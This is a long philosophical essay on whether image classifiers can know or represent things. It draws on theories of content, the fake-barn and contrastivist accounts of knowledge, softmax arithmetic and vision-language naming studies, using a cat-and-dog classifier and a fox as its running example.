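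Freiesleben and König (2023) argue in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* that misleading maps are popular partly because researchers often promote new methods with maps that are brightest exactly where people would look. They distinguish a justification, which is a good reason for a decision, from an explanation, which is the actual reason. The tabby's ears are a good reason to answer "cat", so a map that highlights them looks convincing, but the classifier may have answered because of the sofa.

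They also object to methods that test a classifier on inputs unlike its training data, since its answers to these reveal little about how it handles normal pictures. Such inputs include photographs with half their patches greyed out and photographs cut into 36 shuffled squares. This weakens the result about the shapes of parts, because ResNet50 may have failed on the shuffled photographs partly for lack of training on similar pictures, whereas most people have experience with jigsaw puzzles.

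Freiesleben and König don't conclude that heat maps are worthless. Every simple explanation of a complicated model leaves something out, in their view, so researchers need several methods that bring out different aspects. The horse case is convincing for this reason. The heat map directed the team's attention to a corner of the picture, but the evidence that the tag mattered came from deleting it and from adding it to the car. (Other methods try to name what a network responds to inside, and they need the same kind of check.)

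### Mistakes, or patterns that people miss

If networks rely on patterns that people can't see, those patterns could be accidents of the data or facts about the world. In 2020, Buckner divided the features that predict a label but make no sense to people into artefacts and real patterns in the data that only non-human processing can detect. The blue strips at the edges of the aeroplane photographs are plainly an artefact of the engineers' own software. A faint regularity in how light falls on cat fur, if there is one, would be a real pattern.

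Buckner compares the real but unfamiliar patterns with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman defined "grue" so that a thing is grue if it is first examined before some future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue. People think green is the right property to generalize from, but the emeralds examined so far don't show that it is. A network that generalizes from a property people have no word for might be making a mistake like expecting blue emeralds, or it might have found a property worth naming.

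The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues doesn't settle which of these is true, because the test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs. If someone added the tag from the horse photographs to pictures of cars, labeled them "horse", and trained a new classifier on them, it would recognize ordinary horse photographs from the collection that have the tag, even though the tag is an artefact. A better test would use photographs from other cameras, countries and photographers. A pattern that still predicted "cat" in those photographs would be much harder to dismiss as an artefact.

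If a pattern passes this test, the fact that people can't see it gives a reliabilist no more reason to reject the classifier's answers than to reject the chick sorter's. Users could learn from the classifier that a blurred photograph shows a cat, even if they don't understand how anyone could tell.

That lack of understanding is a loss in science, and Boge calls it the "Actually Smart Hans" problem. He imagines the opposite of Clever Hans, a network that appears to rely on meaningless clues but has in fact found something important. It would predict experimental results from features that are present throughout the data and scientifically fruitful, but for which scientists have no concept. Because he thinks networks have only stand-ins for concepts, he doubts that such a network could explain what it had found.

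AlphaFold, a Google program, predicts the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods. In 2020, a staff member of Foldit, an online protein-folding game, wrote that AlphaFold had improved the prediction of a protein's structure from its sequence without directly increasing anyone's understanding of how the two are related. This shows that prediction can improve faster than understanding, but not that AlphaFold relies on a property unknown to biologists.

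Boge also describes a network called SciNet, which learned to predict the future positions of a simulated swinging pendulum from its past positions. Its design forced all the information through three units in the middle. After training, one unit's activity matched the damping of the swing, another's matched the spring constant in the equation of motion, and the third unit was barely active. Nobody had given the network either quantity. The researchers could recognize them because they already knew the equation, and so knew what to plot against the units' activity. They wouldn't know what to plot for a property that no physicist has thought of.

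## What the name on an output refers to

The word "cat" on the screen means cats because English speakers use it that way. But an engineer could swap "cat" with another word in the list of labels without changing anything inside the network, so the word's meaning doesn't show that the network's own output means anything. The output that goes up for a picture of a tabby on a windowsill might stand for cats, photographs of cats, furry textures, or nothing.

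What an output refers to determines what counts as a mistake. Suppose the automatic camera photographs a fox crossing the garden at dusk, and the classifier gives "cat" 90 per cent. The classifier is wrong if the output stands for cats, but right if it stands for cats or foxes at dusk. The argument that a classifier knows facts starts from the claim that its answer is true, and an answer can't be true or false unless it is about something.

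An engineer can find the exact unit in the network that responds to both the tabby and the fox, and still not know whether it represents cats or only fluffy-looking things. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* borrows a distinction from philosophers that separates the two questions. The unit's activity is the vehicle of the representation, and whatever it represents is the content. Researchers often use the word "feature" for both. The post quotes a well-known paper that uses it for both the floppy-ear detectors inside a network and the heads of the dogs in the pictures.

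### Horses, cows and a fox at dusk

Jerry Fodor explained in the 1980s why a mental state can't simply mean whatever causes it. Horses cause people to think "horse", but on a dark night a cow can cause the same thought. If the thought means whatever causes it, then it means "horse or cow on a dark night". The cow fits that description, so the person who took it for a horse made no mistake. The same reasoning applies to every other mistake, so on this theory nobody could ever be wrong about anything. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the meaning becomes a list of things joined by "or".

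The classifier's "cat" output goes up for cats, but also for one particular fox, a cat-shaped cushion, and some dog photographs with alterations too small to see. A theory of what the output means has to explain why it refers only to cats and why the other cases are errors.

### What causes the output

Fred Dretske tried to do this with the notion of information. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he held that a signal carries the information that something is a cat only if the signal makes it certain:

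$$P(\text{cat} \mid \text{signal}) = 1$$

The left side is the probability that the thing is a cat, given the signal. A classifier that is right 98 times in 100 doesn't meet this standard, and a signal that did meet it could never be wrong. Dretske allowed for error by treating the learning period separately. While a child learns the word "cat", her teacher makes sure that the new mental state occurs only in response to cats. After the lessons end, the state still represents cats, even if a fox later triggers it.

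This suits a classifier rather well, since its training ends at a definite step. Fodor objected that it also matters what would have happened if a misleading case had turned up during training. Just before training ended, the network would probably have responded to the fox as it does now, so training had linked the output to both cats and foxes at dusk, and simply happened to include no foxes. A defender can reply that someone would have marked the response to the fox as a mistake, and training would have corrected the network. But then the standard for a correct response comes from a person who already knows what a cat is.

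Fodor's own solution was that mistakes depend on correct uses. Cows cause the thought "horse" only because horses do, whereas horses would still cause it if cows never did. This gives the right result for the fox, which raises the "cat" score only because it resembles the cats the network learned from. The rule works less well for fur, because cats raise the score only through patterns in the picture, and the same patterns raise it when there is no cat, as with the cushion. By Fodor's rule, the output should therefore stand for the patterns, and since the fox's picture has them too, the classifier was right about it.

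Dretske offered an answer to this difficulty in his 1986 paper *Misrepresentation*. An animal that keeps learning can always find new signs of the same thing, so there is no fixed list of signs for its inner state to stand for. The only constant is the thing itself. A classifier whose weights no longer change does have a fixed list, which contains every possible picture it would label "cat". The causes of that label don't rule out reading it as "a picture from that list", and on that reading the classifier never makes a mistake.

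### What training selected it for

Ruth Millikan and, in his later work, Dretske appealed to function instead. A heart pumps blood and makes noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is why animals with hearts survived. A thing can have a function and fail to perform it, which is what a theory of error needs.

Dretske's example was a kind of bacterium that contains tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, these pull it towards magnetic north and therefore downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill it. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead it up into that water. One could describe the magnets' pull as a false signal about where the safe water is, or as a true signal about the local magnetic field. Millikan decides by asking what the user of the signal needs. The bacterium needs water without oxygen and has no use for magnetic north, so the signal is about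 the water, and it was false.

Training does for a network roughly what natural selection did for the bacterium. But it rewarded responses to the fur and sofas that appeared with cats as well as to the cats themselves, so this history alone doesn't make the network's response to the fox a mistake.

Millikan's question about the user helps more. Suppose the classifier's output controls a cat flap, and the flap lets the fox in. The householder installed the flap to admit cats, so the signal that opened it was wrong. Controlling a cat flap wouldn't turn the output into a belief, but it does make clearer what the output is about. Millikan allows artefacts to get their functions from their makers' purposes, so this is a legitimate answer, but the function then comes from the householder as well as from the training.

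### The giraffe light

Another view, which may seem simpler, is that an output means what its makers or users intend. On this view, the answer was wrong because the engineer intended the first output to mean "cat", and a fox isn't a cat.

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) discusses this view through a dialogue between a philosopher and Alfred, a sceptical engineer. Alfred thinks that programs don't literally tell anyone anything. In his view, when medical software prints that a mole is probably malignant, the doctor or the programmer is making the claim. The philosopher replies with StopSignDetector, an imaginary network in a self-driving car with a red light that blinks at stop signs. Suppose a programmer decides that the blinking light will announce giraffes, but doesn't change the code. If her intention fixes the meaning, the car now has a very bad giraffe detector.

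Alfred agrees that secret plans like this shouldn't count. The example is a weaker objection to counting intentions that people share. If the manual said "giraffe" and safari companies bought the device to spot giraffes, their guides could fairly complain that the light was nearly always wrong. Their complaint would be about what the light meant to them, regardless of what the network had trained on.

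### Labelling as a kind of baptism

Cappelen and Dever's own proposal starts from the history of the network. They are externalists about content, meaning they think that what a word or thought is about depends partly on things outside the head. In their view, searching a network's weights for its meaning is the same mistake as examining the threads of a banknote to find out why it is valuable.

Cappelen and Dever adapt Saul Kripke's account of names. Parents name a baby, other people pick up the name from them, and each speaker intends to use it for the same person as the speaker before. Someone at the far end of this chain can talk about the physicist Richard Feynman without knowing anything that sets him apart from other physicists. A network can't give something a name or intend to follow other speakers' use of it, so Cappelen and Dever argue that the labelled training examples fix what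 its outputs refer to. The "cat" output stands for cats because training scored the network against pictures that people had marked as cats. On this account, the network makes a mistake when it labels a fox "cat", even if fur alone drives the score.

The account needs more detail, as its proponents point out. Suppose three foxes in the training pictures had been labelled "cat". All the pictures with that label would then have in common that each shows a cat or one of those three foxes. But the person who labelled them meant to pick out cats, and only a rule based on what she meant gives the ordinary answer that "cat" refers to cats. The account therefore has to appeal to intentions again. This appeal is more plausible than the earlier one, because her labels shaped the weights, whereas the perverse programmer's plan had no effect on anything.

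The choice of penalty may matter too. Cappelen and Dever consider the idea that an output stands for the simplest property that would keep the network's penalty low. If the network lowers its "cat" share for a picture of a cat from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the logarithmic penalty rises by half, from 4.6 to 6.9. The Brier score, a penalty that adds up the squared errors, rises by less than 2 per cent, from 1.960 to 1.996. A few very confident mistakes about foxes would therefore count heavily against the reading "cat" and in favour of "cat or fox" under the logarithmic penalty, but much less under the Brier score.

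They propose choosing whichever of these rules leaves the system's users with the most knowledge. They take this idea from Timothy Williamson, who would interpret a speaker in the way that credits the speaker with the most knowledge. Their example is a network that rates loan applicants and often misjudges people who speculate in bitcoin. The bank may learn more by taking the output "high risk" to mean "high risk or a bitcoin speculator" if many applicants speculate in bitcoin, but the plain reading may serve it better if few do.

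This seems to go wrong for the camera. By the same reasoning, its output could mean "cat or fox" in a garden full of foxes and "cat" in a sixth-floor flat. It would be odd if moving the camera changed what its output meant, and odder still if calling foxes "cat" often enough made that output correct. A householder who finds forty foxes labelled "cat" concludes that the classifier is bad at recognising foxes. The part of the account that uses the labels explains why she is right without needing the principle about knowledge.

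### What makes it a stop sign detector

Someone might drop the idea of meaning and treat the blinking light only as evidence of a stop sign, as smoke is evidence of fire. The user would then need to know only how good the evidence is.

Cappelen and Dever doubt that this is any easier. Training shows only that the network responds to some property of pictures, which they call S. Most of the training pictures with stop signs had S and most of the others didn't, but S may be too complicated for anyone to put into words. A second network trained on the same pictures could end up responding to a different property. Adversarial examples show that either S or a stop sign can be present without the other. Cappelen and Dever conclude that users have no good reason to expect the two to occur together in new pictures, and so can't simply assume that they have a reliable stop sign detector.

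That is too strong. If the light has been right about thousands of pictures that weren't used in training, its users have ordinary grounds for expecting it to be right about similar ones. The remark about the word "misclassification" is a stronger point. An altered picture can cause a misclassification only if the network's answer was about stop signs. A person who treats the "cat" output purely as evidence can call it misleading in the case of the fox, but not mistaken, just as a pavement wet from street cleaning is misleading evidence of rain but hasn't made a mistake. Evidence may be all that many users need, including the owner of the camera.

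### Words borrowed from other speakers

Hilary Putnam admitted in 1975 that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He argued that his word "elm" still meant elms because he belonged to a community in which some people can tell the two apart. In 1979 Tyler Burge imagined a man who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. Doctors use the word only for a disease of the joints, and the man would accept their correction, so he has a false belief about arthritis rather than a true one about some other ailment.

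If a classifier belonged to such a community, its "cat" would mean cats no matter what triggered it, and applying it to the fox would clearly be a mistake. But with an ordinary classifier, only the people who read the screen use the word.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin has asked which machines could share human concepts in this way. He starts from the idea that what a system represents depends on what it needs to keep track of to do its job. The job of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was to continue texts, so in his view it represented words such as "skin" and "rash" but not skin or rashes themselves. It correctly answered 64.3 per cent of the questions in a trivia test. Butlin explains this by saying that true sentences tend to be common, and he expects such a model to repeat common misconceptions too.

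A chatbot that diagnoses illnesses has a different job, since to do it well it must keep track of whether the patient really has a rash. It would also have reason to follow how other speakers use words. If it called a scribble in marker pen a "tattoo" and the patient corrected it, it should use the word differently from then on. Butlin argues that such a chatbot could have the concept of a rash without receiving a picture of one, provided that it could also combine its representations freely, as Evans requires. His two examples are now more alike, because companies make chatbots by training language models further. By his test, training that rewarded correct diagnoses could give a language model a job that concerns patients.

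The cat-and-dog classifier's results are mixed. It passes the test GPT-3 failed, because its task concerns animals, but it can't combine "cat" with anything. It follows other speakers only during training, when it adjusts to people's labels, so the householder can't correct it about the fox. The word on the screen is still wrong, because she belongs to the community.

### Whether a camera grounds a symbol

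So far, recognizing the fox as a mistake has always required someone who knows what a cat is, whether a teacher, a householder or the person who marked the pictures. Stevan Harnad described this kind of dependence in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagined trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. A computer that only handles symbols is in the same position, so Harnad called the meaning of its symbols "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He asked how the meaning could belong to the system itself.

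He proposed tying the simplest symbols to the senses through learned detectors, and suggested neural networks for this. Other symbols could then get their meaning from combinations of these. A child who can recognize horses and stripes can recognize the first zebra she sees if she has heard that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

An image classifier is almost the component Harnad asked for. Its "cat" output depends on light that reached a camera, not on dictionary definitions, so the camera breaks the circle of characters defined only by other characters. But this connection to the picture doesn't solve the disjunction problem, because light from the fox reached the camera in the same way. Harnad also wanted grounded symbols to combine, as "horse" and "stripes" do, but the classifier can't combine "cat" with other symbols.

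### When the name does some of the work

In a vision-language model such as CLIP, the name is part of the calculation, so rewording it can change the answer. Researchers found that CLIP sorts pictures better when each name comes with descriptions written by GPT-3, such as "waffle, which has a round shape". A natural explanation was that CLIP used the descriptions to recognize waffles.

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested this by replacing the descriptions with random words and strings of characters, such as "foot loud". They used 30 of these per category and averaged the results. Across eight collections of pictures, one version of CLIP was right on 57.34 per cent with plain names, 58.56 per cent with GPT-3's descriptions and 58.57 per cent with the random additions. With two other versions, the real descriptions beat the random additions by 0.2 and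 0.6 points. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from averaging over many slightly different sentences, and very little from what the sentences mean.

Accuracy improved more when Roth and colleagues added a word for the general kind of thing, such as "food" or "breed", to the plain names. The average rose to 58.96 per cent. Well over half of that rise came from a single collection of satellite images, where adding "land use" raised accuracy from 40.78 to 48.86 per cent.

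Changing the name itself can have a far larger effect. *Prompting Scientific Names for Zero-Shot Species Recognition* reports a further test, in which a large OpenCLIP model sorted photographs of 200 bird species. It got 6.92 per cent right with scientific names and 76.27 per cent with common English names. On 102 kinds of flower, scientific names did slightly better, with 77.28 per cent against 73.49. The paper attributes the poor results with scientific names to their absence from the training texts. That explanation fits the flowers, because nearly all of their scientific names appear in the texts. It fits the birds less well, because 190 of their 200 scientific names appear there too. How often a name occurs, and whether it occurs next to a picture of the right bird, probably matter more than whether it occurs at all.

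Many collections also have poor names, because their makers needed only to keep the categories apart. In *Renovating Names in Open-Vocabulary Segmentation Benchmarks*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2024) renamed the categories in collections where people had outlined each object. "Field" might mean grassland or a sports ground, and "cradle" might mean a holder for a phone. The team used captions of the pictures to find words that often went with each category, and had GPT-4, a later language model, suggest more exact names. Another model then chose the best name for each object. Models trained with the new names did up to 15 per cent better in relative terms, although they learned from the same outlines.

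Rewording an instruction can change how well a model performs even when the meaning stays the same. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) tests models that control robots from written instructions. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points for one model and 56 for another, and writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised the rate by 44 points. The researchers were searching for wordings with large effects, so these are not typical cases. For one model, 44 per cent of the pairs of wordings they tried made a significant difference on tasks from its final training, compared with 5 per cent on other tasks. They suspect that the model had memorized particular phrases.

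*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It compares sentences that use different names for the same ImageNet category, such as "tench" and "Tinca" for a fish. The models usually compute similar numbers for the two sentences. But similar numbers don't guarantee accuracy, because a small shift could put the wrong name ahead among 200 similar birds.

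### Knowing the name and knowing the category

CLIP's image network computes the same numbers for a photograph whatever names the engineer types. The success with common names shows that these numbers already separate most of the 200 birds. The Latin names fail because the model doesn't link them to the groups it can already tell apart, much as a birdwatcher might know every warbler by sight but not know their Latin names.

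Accuracy with one set of names is therefore a poor measure of whether a model knows the categories. Engineers can leave out the names and give each new photograph the category of the labelled photographs whose numbers are most like its own. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports tests both with and without names. It also reports that the original ImageNet category names work less well than OpenAI's revised list.

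A name can also refer to a category that the model can't recognize. When an engineer types *Lepus timidus*, she refers to mountain hares, even if CLIP matches the name to the wrong photographs. Similarly, Putnam referred to elms when he used the word "elm", though he couldn't tell an elm from a beech.

*VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports evidence that newer models that can talk about pictures often compare things in them by turning those things into words and then working with the words. This works better for a cat and a dog than for two shapes that nobody has named. Training on the comparison itself reduced the models' reliance on names, and the skill carried over to shapes that were new to them. The models could evidently learn to compare things without having words for them.

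Names don't always match categories one to one, either. *BioCLIP* (2023), which describes a version of CLIP for biology, notes that a species can have several common names and that one common name can cover several species. For example, "robin" refers to different birds in England and America. An engineer in Leeds and another in Boston could type "a photo of a robin" and get the same score for the same picture of the American bird, but only the engineer in Leeds would have reason to call a match a mistake.

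## How a choice between two categories changes what is known

A fox crosses the garden again, and the cat-and-dog network gives the photograph raw scores of 2.0 for cat and 0.5 for dog. Since $e^{2.0}$ is about 7.39 and $e^{0.5}$ about 1.65, softmax gives "cat" 7.39/9.04, or about 82 per cent. Anyone who sees only this result, and not the photograph, will think a cat probably came by.

Suppose an engineer adds a third output, "fox", without changing the rest of the network. The same photograph gets a fox score of 4.0. Because $e^{4.0}$ is about 54.60, the bottom of the fraction rises from 9.04 to 63.64.

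| Output | Raw score | Share with two outputs | Share with three outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 82% | 12% |
| dog | 0.5 | 18% | 3% |
| fox | 4.0 | – | 86% |

The share for "cat" has fallen by 70 points, although the picture and the cat score are the same as before. The ratio of cat to dog hasn't changed at all:

$$\frac{p_{\text{cat}}}{p_{\text{dog}}} = \frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{0.5}} = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$$

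Both shares have the same denominator, which cancels, so no other output can affect their ratio. The 82 per cent therefore compares cat only with dog, and doesn't measure how likely the picture is to show a cat.

Good calibration wouldn't remove the problem. Suppose the engineers test the network on photographs of cats and dogs, and find that exactly 82 of every 100 pictures it rates "cat" at 82 per cent show cats. If the garden camera then sends in 100 such pictures and 100 pictures of foxes that get the same rating, only 82 of the 200 show cats, or 41 per cent, even though the 82 per cent figure is still correct for the cats and dogs.

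### Fake barns and painted mules

An old sense of "know" suits this network. Goldman quotes it from the Oxford English Dictionary as "to distinguish (one thing) from (another)", as when Hamlet knows a hawk from a handsaw. People still say that a child doesn't know right from left. Goldman's condition on perceptual knowledge extends this sense to facts. It requires a person to distinguish the truth only from relevant alternatives, because nobody would know anything about the world if they had to distinguish it from every possible alternative.

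Goldman's best-known example is Henry, who is driving through the countryside and naming things for his son. He has a clear view of a barn and says it's a barn. Most people would say he knows this. But suppose the district is full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road, and Henry happens to have looked at a real one. Most people would no longer say he knows, although his eyesight, his evidence and the barn are the same. Goldman's explanation is that a fake was always possible, but the fakes nearby make that possibility relevant.

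Foxes can keep the classifier from knowing that it has been shown a cat, just as the barn fronts keep Henry from knowing that he sees a barn. Suppose the camera photographs a ginger cat from behind at dusk, and the network correctly answers "cat". If a fox in the same pose would have produced the same answer through the same features, then in a garden that foxes visit, the network doesn't know that this is a cat. In a sixth-floor flat, where there are no foxes, the same network's answer to the same picture could be knowledge, if the answer counts as a belief. Foxes don't raise this problem for the tabby on the windowsill in either place, because no fox looks like that in daylight, just as no wolf looks like Oscar's dachshund.

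It is unclear how close the fakes have to be. Goldman asks whether it would matter if the only barn fronts were in Sweden, or if a single one had once stood there. He leaned towards the view that the meaning of "know" doesn't fix the relevant alternatives for every situation, and that people's choice of alternatives depends on how likely these are and on what the speaker is thinking about. On this view, a householder who has just read about urban foxes may deny that the classifier knows there was a cat, while her neighbour, who has never thought about foxes, says that it does. In *Fake Barns and Our Epistemological Theorizing*, García Rodríguez (2018) attributes part of the difficulty to an ambiguity about which visual ability Henry is supposed to have, and concludes that Henry has limited knowledge that there is a barn ahead.

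In Dretske's example, a father at the zoo tells his son that the animals in a pen are zebras, and he seems to know this. If they are zebras, they aren't mules disguised to look like zebras. But Dretske denied that the father knows they aren't disguised mules, since such mules would look the same to him. He therefore rejected closure, the principle that a person who knows something also knows everything that obviously follows from it.

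In *Are There Counterexamples to the Closure Principle?*, Vogel defends closure by pointing to what the father knows about zoos. Zoos generally show genuine animals, and disguising a mule would be a lot of trouble. The father's belief that the animals are zebras also relies on this background. Vogel imagines a driver in the American West who stops beside a ranch and sees a striped, horse-like animal in a pen. It looks just like the one in the zoo, but it's far from clear that the driver knows it's a zebra.

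The classifier is more like the driver than the father, because it has only the picture. "It's a cat" implies "it's not a fox", and a woman in a sixth-floor flat knows that foxes don't get up there. If Vogel is right that the look of the animal isn't enough, the network doesn't know that it's a cat even in the flat, though the woman who reads the screen may. Goldman's account is less demanding. Henry doesn't need any information about fakes in an ordinary district, because a fake isn't a relevant alternative there. Stine (1976) likewise holds that a person need only rule out the alternatives that are relevant in the context, which at an ordinary zoo don't normally include painted mules.

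Raising the percentage wouldn't settle the matter. Vogel notes that someone with one ticket in a huge lottery doesn't seem to know it will lose, however long the odds. Many people also feel they know where they parked their car but don't feel they know that it hasn't been stolen, although the two are about equally likely to be true. Similarly, a householder whose camera labels one fox "cat" for every thousand cats can be almost certain that last night's visitor was a cat and still hesitate to say she knows it wasn't a fox.

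### Cat rather than dog

Schaffer (2004), in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism*, presents a theory of knowledge that closely parallels the network's ratio of cat to dog. He argues that knowledge always relates a person to a fact and a contrast, so the full form of "she knows that it's a cat" is "she knows that it's a cat rather than a dog". "Ann prefers vanilla" is incomplete in much the same way, because Ann may prefer vanilla to strawberry but not to chocolate.

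Schaffer's example is Mikey, who can tell Coke from Sprite but not from Pepsi. When Mikey has a glass of Coke, he knows that it's Coke rather than Sprite, but not that it's Coke rather than Pepsi. On Schaffer's view, there is no further question of whether he simply knows that it's Coke.

In the same way, the network may know that a picture of a ginger cat shows a cat rather than a dog without knowing that it shows a cat rather than a fox. When the picture shows a fox, the network knows neither, because nobody can know something false. The 82 per cent then reflects only that, judged by the network's features, the fox is more like the cats in the training pictures than the dogs.

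Schaffer also explains what can be inferred from contrastive knowledge. If someone knows that an animal is a cat rather than a dog, she can infer that it's a cat or a fox rather than a dog, which is a weaker claim. She can also infer that it's a cat rather than a spaniel, because spaniels are dogs. She can't infer that it's a cat rather than a fox, or that it's a cat rather than either a dog or a fox. These rules preserve a version of closure without implying that Mikey knows anything about Pepsi.

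The inference about spaniels is a problem for anyone who measures knowledge by an average success rate. Suppose the network is right on 98 dogs in 100, but one dog in 100 is a Pomeranian and the network labels every Pomeranian "cat". The network is very reliable at telling cats from dogs even though it can't tell cats from Pomeranians. A reliabilist who accepts Schaffer's rules must therefore require a good success rate on every kind of dog, which is much more than the usual test score shows.

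Schaffer supports his theory with evidence from how people talk. Suppose Holmes has found Mary's fingerprints at the scene of a theft but hasn't checked what she took. It sounds right to say that Holmes knows Mary rather than Peter stole the bicycle, but wrong to say that he knows Mary stole the bicycle rather than the wagon. In *The contrast-sensitivity of knowledge ascriptions*, Schaffer criticises the three main attempts to explain such differences without making knowledge itself contrastive.

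A rival theory, contextualism, holds that the word "know" stands for different things in different conversations, as "I" does for different speakers. Schaffer objects that this makes it impossible to keep a running score of what someone has found out. Under contextualism, once anybody mentions Pepsi, it becomes false that Mikey knows the drink is Coke, and his ability to rule out Sprite no longer counts. Engineers keep the kind of score Schaffer wants in a confusion matrix, a table that counts, for each true category, how many pictures the classifier put under each label. A network can be excellent at telling cats from dogs and terrible at telling cats from foxes, and adding foxes to the table doesn't erase the result for cats and dogs.

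### An easy pair, and who chooses the contrast

Baumann (2008), in *Contrastivism rather than Something Else?*, objects that Schaffer's theory is implausible for many cases of knowledge and too permissive about what can serve as the contrast. A network with the outputs "cat" and "aeroplane" illustrates the second objection. It could be very accurate by checking for plain blue sky at the top of each picture, and it might label a dog, a teapot or a sofa "cat". On Schaffer's theory, it could still know, for most photographs of cats, that they show a cat rather than an aeroplane.

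This seems acceptable, since the words "rather than an aeroplane" show how little the network knows. Goldman's account gives a stranger result. In a collection that contains only cats and aeroplanes against blue skies, there may be no relevant situation in which the same appearance leads to a false answer, so the network could know without qualification that a picture shows a cat, just as a zoologist would. Schaffer's version is better here because it includes the easy contrast in the description of what the network knows, instead of treating it only as a feature of the collection.

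On Schaffer's account, ordinary language supplies the contrast, through a "rather than" clause, a stressed word or the question people are discussing. With a classifier, the contrast that matters to the user can differ from the one built into the program. For example, a householder who hears a rustle wants to know whether it's her cat or a fox, but the engineer chose the categories "cat" and "dog". Even if the network knows whether the animal is a cat or a dog, the householder still doesn't learn whether it's her cat or a fox.

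Some philosophers think people can also know things without any contrast. *Contrastive Knowledge* (2013) defends a milder theory, on which contrasts best explain the role the concept of knowledge plays in everyday life, but people can still think in terms of plain knowing. Someone could also keep plain knowledge by moving the contrast into the known fact, so that the network knows that *if* the picture shows a cat or a dog, it shows a cat. The difficulty is that elementary logic counts an "if" sentence as true whenever its first part is false, so the network would be right about the fox whether it answered "cat" or "dog". Schaffer's form avoids this problem because it requires the picture to show a cat.

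### "Dog" and "not a cat"

A yes-or-no question looks like one more choice between two categories. A program that answers "cat" or "not a cat" often has a single raw score $s$, which it turns into a percentage for "cat" with this formula:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

If $s$ is 1.5, the gap between the fox's two scores, "cat" gets 82 per cent, as before. This formula is the same calculation as softmax with two outputs, so the difference comes from the training pictures.

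An engineer can collect a fair sample of dogs, because dogs have a lot in common. No collection could be a fair sample of the category "not a cat", because foxes, teapots, lawns and aeroplanes all belong to it and have nothing else in common. If the "not a cat" training images show only dogs, cars and furniture, the network learns to separate cats from those things and may still classify a fox as a cat.

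SEMIA's *Feature Extraction and Classification*, a post from a University of Amsterdam project on browsing film archives, explains that the usual kind of classifier learns what distinguishes the categories in a collection, not what each category is like in itself. In its example, colour alone is enough to tell apples from oranges, but in a more varied collection, something red and round could also be a traffic light. So a network usually has to use more of a cat's appearance to separate cats from a large, mixed "not a cat" category than to separate them from dogs.

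In Schaffer's terms, "cat rather than not a cat" is the most demanding contrast because it includes all the others. Anyone who knows it knows without qualification that the picture shows a cat. "Cat rather than dog" covers only a tiny part of that contrast. Both programs show one of two answers, and the danger is that a user who sees "cat" can't tell which two categories the program was choosing between.

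Engineers can also give each category its own yes-or-no output. If a picture of a teapot scores −3.0 for cat and −3.0 for dog, each output shows about 5 per cent, so the program can reject both. Softmax would turn the same scores into 50 per cent each. Separate outputs also allow a picture to belong to both categories or to neither, which suits cases where people dispute the categories, such as two-way gender labels. SEMIA wanted even looser matching, because people who browse an archive may be glad to find pictures of things somewhat like a cat, which a program that decides between "cat" and "not a cat" leaves out.

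### Classifiers that decline to answer

The simplest way to make a classifier more cautious is to set a threshold. If the program answers only when one category has at least 90 per cent, it gives no answer for the fox with 82 per cent. But another fox with scores of 4.0 and 0.5 gets 97 per cent for "cat" and passes. A threshold mainly catches pictures that could show either a cat or a dog, such as a blurred animal under a hedge, and is much less reliable for pictures that show neither.

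Part of the difficulty is that softmax can represent doubt only by dividing the percentages more evenly. *A Neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (Kilicdere, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2026) describes a classifier that can assign support to sets of labels as well as to single ones. The method first groups the training images by their features, and when images with different labels fall into the same group, those labels form a set. The classifier then learns how strongly an image supports each set, and any support left over goes to the whole list of labels.

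Suppose the method assigns 0.3 of a photograph's support to "cat", 0.1 to "dog" and 0.6 to "cat or dog". To get ordinary percentages, it divides the 0.6 equally, which makes 60 per cent for cat and 40 for dog. For another photograph, it might assign 0.6 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog" directly, which gives the same percentages. Softmax would show only these percentages for both photographs, even though the second contains evidence for both animals, perhaps a cat's ears and a dog's collar, and the first contains hardly any evidence for either.

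Kilicdere and colleagues tested the method on two collections whose labels come in two levels, such as "maple" and "tree". On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things, the average gap between the stated percentages and the actual success rate fell from 3.4 points with softmax to about 0.9 with the method. Accuracy on the finer labels rose from 79.0 per cent to as much as 85.1. On CIFAR-100, a collection of everyday objects and animals, accuracy stayed at about 86 per cent. The finer and broader labels agreed in more than 97 per cent of cases on both collections, so the program seldom chose "maple" without also choosing "tree".

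Calibration improves only modestly, because the softmax classifier was off by just 3.4 points to begin with. These figures also don't cover the fox, since engineers can measure calibration only where the correct answer is on the list. In the small example, the whole list is "cat or dog". Putting all the support there means "one of these two, but there's no telling which", which is still false of a fox.

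A third output called "neither" would have the same weakness as "not a cat", because someone has to choose the pictures to train it on. "Epistemic classifiers", which answer "I don't know" when the nearest training images don't support the label, have a better chance of working, since a picture can be unlike all of those images. They would still fail if the network's features put foxes among the cats, because a fox's nearest neighbours would then all be cats and support the wrong label.

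### Whether a category includes its limits

Suppose a bank clerk sorts ten-pound notes from twenties all day without a mistake, then puts a foreign banknote with the tens because it is about the same colour. It would be fair to say that he knows tens from twenties, but less clear that he knows a ten-pound note when he sees one. He doesn't have to detect every forgery to know that, just as Henry doesn't have to see through every barn front. But if he accepts anything of roughly the right colour, he has learned to tell the two piles apart without yet knowing what belongs in either.

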